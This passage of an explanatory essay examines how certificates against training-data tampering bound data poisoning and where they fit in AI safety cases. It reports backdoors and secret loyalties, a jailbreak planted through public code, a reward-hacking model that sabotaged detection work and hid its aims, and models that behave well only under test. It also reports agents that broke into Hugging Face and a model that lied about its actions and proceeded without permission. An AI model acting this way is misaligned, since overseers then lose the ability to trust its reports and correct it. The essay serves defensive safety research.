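The probabilities in a DP certificate normally describe the training procedure, not the particular model it produces. VaultGemma's limit of 2.2% for five poisoned units means that if Google repeated the training many times with fresh randomness, at most 2.2% of the resulting models would have the bad behavior. The one model Google released either has the behavior or doesn't. Before training, 2.2% is a reasonable limit on the risk. Afterwards, anything the developer learns about the model can raise or lower the estimated risk, and the certificate doesn't show which.

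Choosing among several models weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one with the best test scores, the limit rises to as much as 22%, because the bad behavior might be correlated with high scores.

DP-SGD's guarantee also depends on random numbers that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who knew the noise beforehand could design poisoned examples around it, and the bound would no longer apply. A leak after the data are final doesn't affect the guarantee, since the attacker can no longer change the examples. AGT's certificates hold even if the attacker knows every detail of training in advance.

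The clean probability of one in a million is also an assumption, and testing can't realistically confirm it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million goes wrong, a developer would need about 3 million runs without a failure, all on a dataset known to be clean. The developer therefore has to argue for the figure. This may be easy for one specific trigger, since a model is very unlikely to learn by chance to respond to a particular odd phrase with gibberish. It is harder if the failure is defined as "some phrase makes the model write gibberish", because clean models may react strangely to a few unusual inputs. If the clean probability of that broader failure is 1%, VaultGemma's bound is 55% for two poisoned units and uninformative for three.

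In randomised smoothing, a large enough lead in the expected vote proves that the winning answer is safe, but the developer has to estimate that lead from a limited number of models. The stated error rate here is instead the chance that an unlucky sample of models makes the lead look larger than it is. Rose and Oprea use an error rate of 0.1%, so over 10,000 test images, up to 10 certificates could be wrong on average for this reason. Training more models makes the estimate more precise, and the developer can choose a lower error rate.

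For random batches, the 1 in 100,000 is the chance that the order of the data puts four poisoned documents in the same batch. AGT's box might then no longer contain the trained model. The developer couldn't discover this by looking at the batches, because only the attacker knows which documents are poisoned.

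## What a tampering certificate would show about alignment

Nobody yet has a useful certificate that covers 1,000 tampered documents anywhere in a frontier model's training. Such a certificate would show that people with limited access to the data could not have planted the behavior it covers, but not that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend. Models can also learn bad behavior from data and reward signals that nobody has tampered with.

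### Protection against planted loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes three ways an attacker could make a model serve the attacker's interests. The mildest is a systematic political bias, which ordinary evaluations catch fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find. The most serious is a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker in all sorts of situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation for this, but that future models may soon have them.

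Outsiders have already put text into training data on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Pliny worked alone, and a government could put far more effort into such an attack.

Testing the finished model is a weak defence. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) planted loyalties in models of three sizes and had auditors look for them by studying the models' behavior. Auditors did better when they knew whom the model served, but they still found few. Monitoring the dataset identified the poisoned examples reliably, and the paper recommends it as the main line of defence. But monitoring won't work for every kind of poison. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a screener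 that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged less than 6% of a fully poisoned dataset.

A tampering certificate doesn't depend on recognising poisoned data, so it would also hold against methods of planting loyalties that nobody has invented yet. It would limit what a website owner, a data supplier or a few corrupt annotators could do. If each annotator contributes 200 preference labels, a certificate that holds for up to 1,000 altered labels covers any five corrupt annotators, whatever labels they give.

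Certificates would also work well with data auditing, one of the defences Banerjee and Aarne recommend. Filters reduce the amount of poisoned data that gets into training, and a certificate covers a limited amount of poisoned data that gets past them.

### The debate over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

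They argue that testing alone can't provide a guarantee, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

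A tampering certificate has a similar structure. The threat model and the training procedure take the place of the world model, the property J is the specification, and a method such as AGT or a vote count is the verifier. The objections to guaranteed safe AI therefore apply here too, though not all equally.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply only to simplified descriptions of the world. The guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered the onboard software but not the landing. This limitation matters less for a tampering certificate because training is a computation. A developer can record the data, program and parameters exactly, which is impossible for the atmosphere of Mars.

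Zac Hatfield-Dodds's objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* applies more directly. He says that a proof based on a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather work out the threats directly. For a tampering certificate, the doubtful assumption is the attacker's budget. No theorem can show that an attacker controls fewer than 1,000 documents, so the developer has to argue for this from supplier records, knowledge of how the web crawler works, and estimates of how much text an attacker could post.

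*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, a developer who thinks an attacker could place between 200 and 800 documents can ask for a certificate that covers 1,000. The post also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that formal methods make them explicit so that other people can challenge them.

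But the post presents guaranteed safe AI as a way to contain a powerful system and still get useful work from it, mainly in areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It doesn't claim that proofs can give a model the right goals. It also says the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

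A certificate of stability avoids part of that difficulty, because proving that tampering could not have changed an answer at all does not require defining a safe answer or a secret loyalty. However, the guarantee is only relative to the model that untampered data would have produced.

### Misalignment without an attacker

Let D be the data a developer actually used and D₀ the data it would have used if nobody had tampered. If the tampering was within the budget, a certificate of stability for a prompt x gives:

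answer of M(D) to x = answer of M(D₀) to x

If the model trained on clean data would have given a deceptive answer, the real model gives one too. The certificate is still valid, but it shows only that tampering within the budget didn't cause the deception.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed that training on a narrow task can cause much broader problems. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions chosen before the experiment, the fine-tuned model's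 rate was about 6%.

The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The assistant's responses were identical, so the difference came from the context. The researchers suggest that the model learns something about the intentions behind the code as well as how to write it. The result also makes it harder to define what counts as a small change to a text, because adding a sentence about a security class to each request changed the character of the resulting model.

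A malicious supplier could deliver such a dataset on purpose, but a developer could also assemble one by accident. A certificate for the developer's own data would then start from the insecure code. Even if it covered changes to 1,000 examples, it would not cover a dataset free of insecure code, because all 6,000 examples would have to change. However, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has this result, because every example contained insecure code and real training sets mix good and bad code.

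In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to real training conditions. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones where they knew cheating was possible. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that the test software counted as success.

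As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. It reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals. Standard safety training with human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary conversations but left much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks, where a model carries out a series of actions.

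The coding tasks were the developer's own and nobody had tampered with them, but the reward signal was flawed. Under a certificate against changes to the training examples, that reward signal would count as part of the training procedure M, so the certificate could be valid for a model that had learned to sabotage. The researchers made cheating more likely by choosing vulnerable tasks and supplying documents about cheating, so their figures don't measure how often this happens in normal development.

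The remedy in their experiments was also unrelated to tampering. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, its broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though it still cheated on nearly every task.

Misconduct has also occurred outside experiments of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An August investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, connected the attack mainly with the agents' interest in how the evaluation was scored, not with poisoned data. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had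 done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. A tampering certificate would have helped OpenAI rule out one possible cause of this behaviour, but it would not have made the model fit to release.

A valid certificate can help investigators who find a harmful answer, because they can stop looking for a small number of poisoned documents and examine the reward signals and the bulk of the data instead. A certificate could also make ordinary tests more informative. If a model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, a test of 30,000 random prompts will find at least one failure about 95% of the time. An attacker could make the failure appear only after a trigger that the test never includes, but an accidental failure is less likely to be hidden in this way.

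This benefit disappears if the model can detect when it is being tested. Skalse and colleagues describe a system that detects features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Such a system could develop without an attacker, and a tampering certificate would not make its test results more trustworthy.

### Certifying against an unknown trigger

Even for planted behavior, most of the certificates in the literature cover one prompt at a time. To exclude a backdoor, a certificate has to cover every prompt that might contain the trigger:

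For every dataset D′ in T(D) and every prompt x in X, the model M(D′) has property J on x.

X is the set of prompts the guarantee covers. If a developer certifies a million prompts and none of them contains the trigger, the certificates don't guarantee how the model behaves when someone uses it. Checking every possible trigger isn't feasible. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years. The trigger might also be longer or work only in a particular context.

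The trigger also doesn't have to look strange. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding agent that introduces security flaws only when it detects signs of American software, such as certain commenting conventions. The attackers could require a second condition, such as the name of a particular company, to keep the behavior hidden during the developer's tests. A proof that covered only ordinary prompts with an odd phrase added would miss this backdoor, because its trigger consists entirely of ordinary features.

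There are several ways to cover a whole class of prompts. AGT's box of possible parameters doesn't depend on the prompt, so in principle a developer could use the same box for every input. The developer would then have to bound the model's answers over all those parameters and inputs at once, which would make the bounds even looser. Differential privacy can bound the probability of a failure defined over every prompt, but VaultGemma's guarantee covered only a handful of poisoned sequences. A developer could also restrict the inputs, for example by having an agent accept only requests that fill in a fixed form. That makes X smaller, but it rules out most of what people use language models for.

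The best alternative may be to compute the certificate when the prompt arrives, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of an agent that helps a financial services worker send money to a client. The interface marks each part of the agent's output with the number of training examples an attacker would have had to change to alter it. If an important detail, such as the amount, is only weakly protected, the interface warns the worker to check it.

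If someone used a planted trigger, the models in the ensemble might disagree, and the answer would come with a warning instead of a strong certificate. The warning protects users only if they act on it. In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments with longer text, the guarantee rarely extended beyond the first eight or so tokens, so users would see warnings in almost every answer and probably learn to ignore them. The method is better suited to short, consequential outputs such as payments or tool calls. It also needs hundreds of models at inference time, and it can't detect a backdoor that all the models inherited from the base model.

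### Defining harm

Even harmless rewording of an output violates stability. Validity allows it but, unlike stability, requires someone to specify exactly which outputs are harmful.

Safe behavior is hard to specify for general language. Skalse and colleagues write that what people specify often differs substantially from what they intend. For example, a rule against mentioning bleach and ammonia in the same answer would block the warning never to mix them. Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on who is asking and what they already know.

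Some harms don't appear in any single output. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the coding agent's flaws look like ordinary programming mistakes, and the attackers keep their rate within the normal range for AI-written software. No single piece of code belongs on a list of forbidden outputs. A model with a secret loyalty might similarly make many defensible recommendations that all slightly favor the same party.

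A developer could instead certify a measurement over many answers. For example, it could ask a model 1,000 questions about foreign policy, have a fixed program score how favorable each answer is to a certain government, and try to prove that tampering could move the average score by at most 2%. This resembles AGT's bounds on average error for household electricity use. But the developer would have to guess which government to test for, and the certificate would miss any favoritism that the scoring program misses. An attacker who knew the questions could plant a loyalty that shows up only in answers to other questions.

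*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying which situations a system must stay out of, rather than trying to capture everything people want. It also suggests using narrow AI systems to look for gaps in the specification, and publishing it so that many people can examine it. These suggestions work well for limited tasks. For example, a bank could require its payment agent to send money only to approved accounts, which is an exact rule that a computer can check.

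But the bank could then enforce the rule directly, with a few lines of ordinary software that block every payment to an unapproved account, whatever the agent had learned in training. Where harm is easy to define, filtering outputs usually takes much less work than proving something about training. A certificate is most useful where nobody can tell from an output whether it is harmful, and in those cases the available guarantee is usually stability, which depends on a model that may itself be misaligned.

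### Tampering outside the training data

A certificate against data poisoning does not protect against changes to the training code, the starting parameters or the finished weights, such as the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues.

Reward functions are a particularly effective place to attack. Suppose one automatic grader scores 10% of the answers in a reinforcement learning run. An attacker who changes a line of its code can affect all of those scores, so counting the change as one tampered item would greatly understate its effect unless the proof allowed for everything the grader influences. A certificate could count corrupt graders, as it might count corrupt data suppliers, but the proof would then have to hold even if one grader gave arbitrary scores throughout the run.

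Insiders may have access to all of this. Davidson and colleagues warn in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that the people who control AI development could make models secretly loyal to them. Insiders could do this openly within the company's own systems, by writing the training data and setting the rewards, and their choices would be the certificate's legitimate starting point.

AI agents may have broad access too. OpenAI's proposed safeguards for training include reviews in which AI agents help clean up the datasets, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A misaligned agent with that job could alter far more than 1,000 examples. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, along with governments, insiders and terrorist organisations.

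One point in the certificate's favor is that Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoning of the pretraining or post-training data the main route for an attack and give other routes a lower priority. They recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs and programs to detect insider threats, which address attackers with more access than a certificate could cover. But an attack can combine data poisoning with inside access. In their scenario, spies steal several engineers' credentials, use them to learn how the company filters its data, and then flood public code repositories with poison designed to pass the filters. The poison arrives as ordinary web data, but knowing the filters could let the spies place more of it than the developer had allowed for.

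### Proofs that a run took place

Cryptographers and machine learning researchers have developed ways to prove that a model came from a declared training run. A tampering certificate covers what the procedure M would produce from any dataset within the budget, and a proof of the run complements it by showing that the deployed weights came from M and a recorded dataset. Without that proof, someone could swap the weights after the developer had computed the certificate.

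In proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the parameters at regular intervals and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals and checks that the results match. The original method allows small differences because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to forge such records with a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed.

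Checking only a sample of steps can also miss small amounts of tampering. Suppose a dishonest trainer adds undeclared poisoned documents to 20 of 350,000 steps, and a verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps. The verifier has an 82% chance of missing all 20. Repeating every step would solve this but would take as much compute as training the model again.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed proof-of-training-data, which lets a verifier check a record of the data and code used to produce a model. One of its tests relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. If a trainer claims to have used certain documents between two saved copies of a model, the later copy should show this effect on those documents. The main experiments used a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

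Both methods require the verifier to see at least some of the data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the prover show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built one for an image network with 10 million parameters. The proof took 130 milliseconds to check, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, proving 350,000 steps would take ten years, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 160,000 times as many parameters.

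A developer could in principle use the same technique to prove that it had calculated a tampering certificate correctly, so that a regulator or a rival could check the guarantee without seeing the training data. This would take even more computation than proving ordinary training, since AGT does more work per step. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly argues that proofs in general could help parties who distrust each other reach agreements.

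None of these proofs shows whether the declared data and rewards were good. In Anthropic's experiment, the model learned to cheat on its coding tasks, and a perfect proof of training would still have confirmed that it was trained on exactly those tasks.

### A place in a safety case

A developer could use a tampering certificate as one piece of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

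In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behavior. It doesn't expect them to be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power soon. Its guidelines include reviews of datasets and graders, tests of alignment, containment, live monitoring and approval by senior leaders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

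A certificate would fit best alongside the dataset reviews, but most of the safety case's claims would need other evidence. The table shows how this might look.

| Claim | Main evidence | Would a tampering certificate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders did not plant dangerous behavior through the data | Dataset reviews, supplier checks | Yes, within its budget and for the prompts it covers |
| The deployed weights came from the declared run | Access controls, logs, proofs of training | No |
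| Training did not reward subversion | Reviews of tasks and graders, alignment tests | No |
| Safeguards would catch a misaligned model | Red-teaming of sandboxes and monitors | No |

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will assess is that "Training did not incentivize subversion." A tampering certificate couldn't settle this claim, because the incentive might come from the developer's own reward signals. It could support the narrower claim that subversion did not come from a small amount of poisoned data.

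Suppose, for illustration, that a developer puts the chance of dangerous behavior from clean training at 5%, from tampering within the budget at 2%, and from all other tampering at 1%. The total risk is at most 8%. A certificate covering every relevant prompt would remove the 2%, but the developer might add back 0.5% because the proof might contain a mistake, as some published certificates have. The total would then be at most 6.5%, most of it from clean training. The certificate would matter more for a system whose behavior without an attacker is already well understood, such as a narrow classifier, or for one that a hostile government has strong reasons to attack.

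OpenAI's guidelines also ask developers to account for remaining risks. thezvi worries about relying on a list of risks, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A certificate partly avoids the problem with lists because it covers attacks within its budget that nobody thought to include. It still relies on a list of assumptions, such as trustworthy training code and a realistic budget, and the safety case would have to defend each one separately.

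The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A certificate for that stage alone would not cover the pretrained model. The safety case would therefore have to state the assumption that the base model is clean, or provide separate evidence from pretraining, where attackers can most easily add documents.
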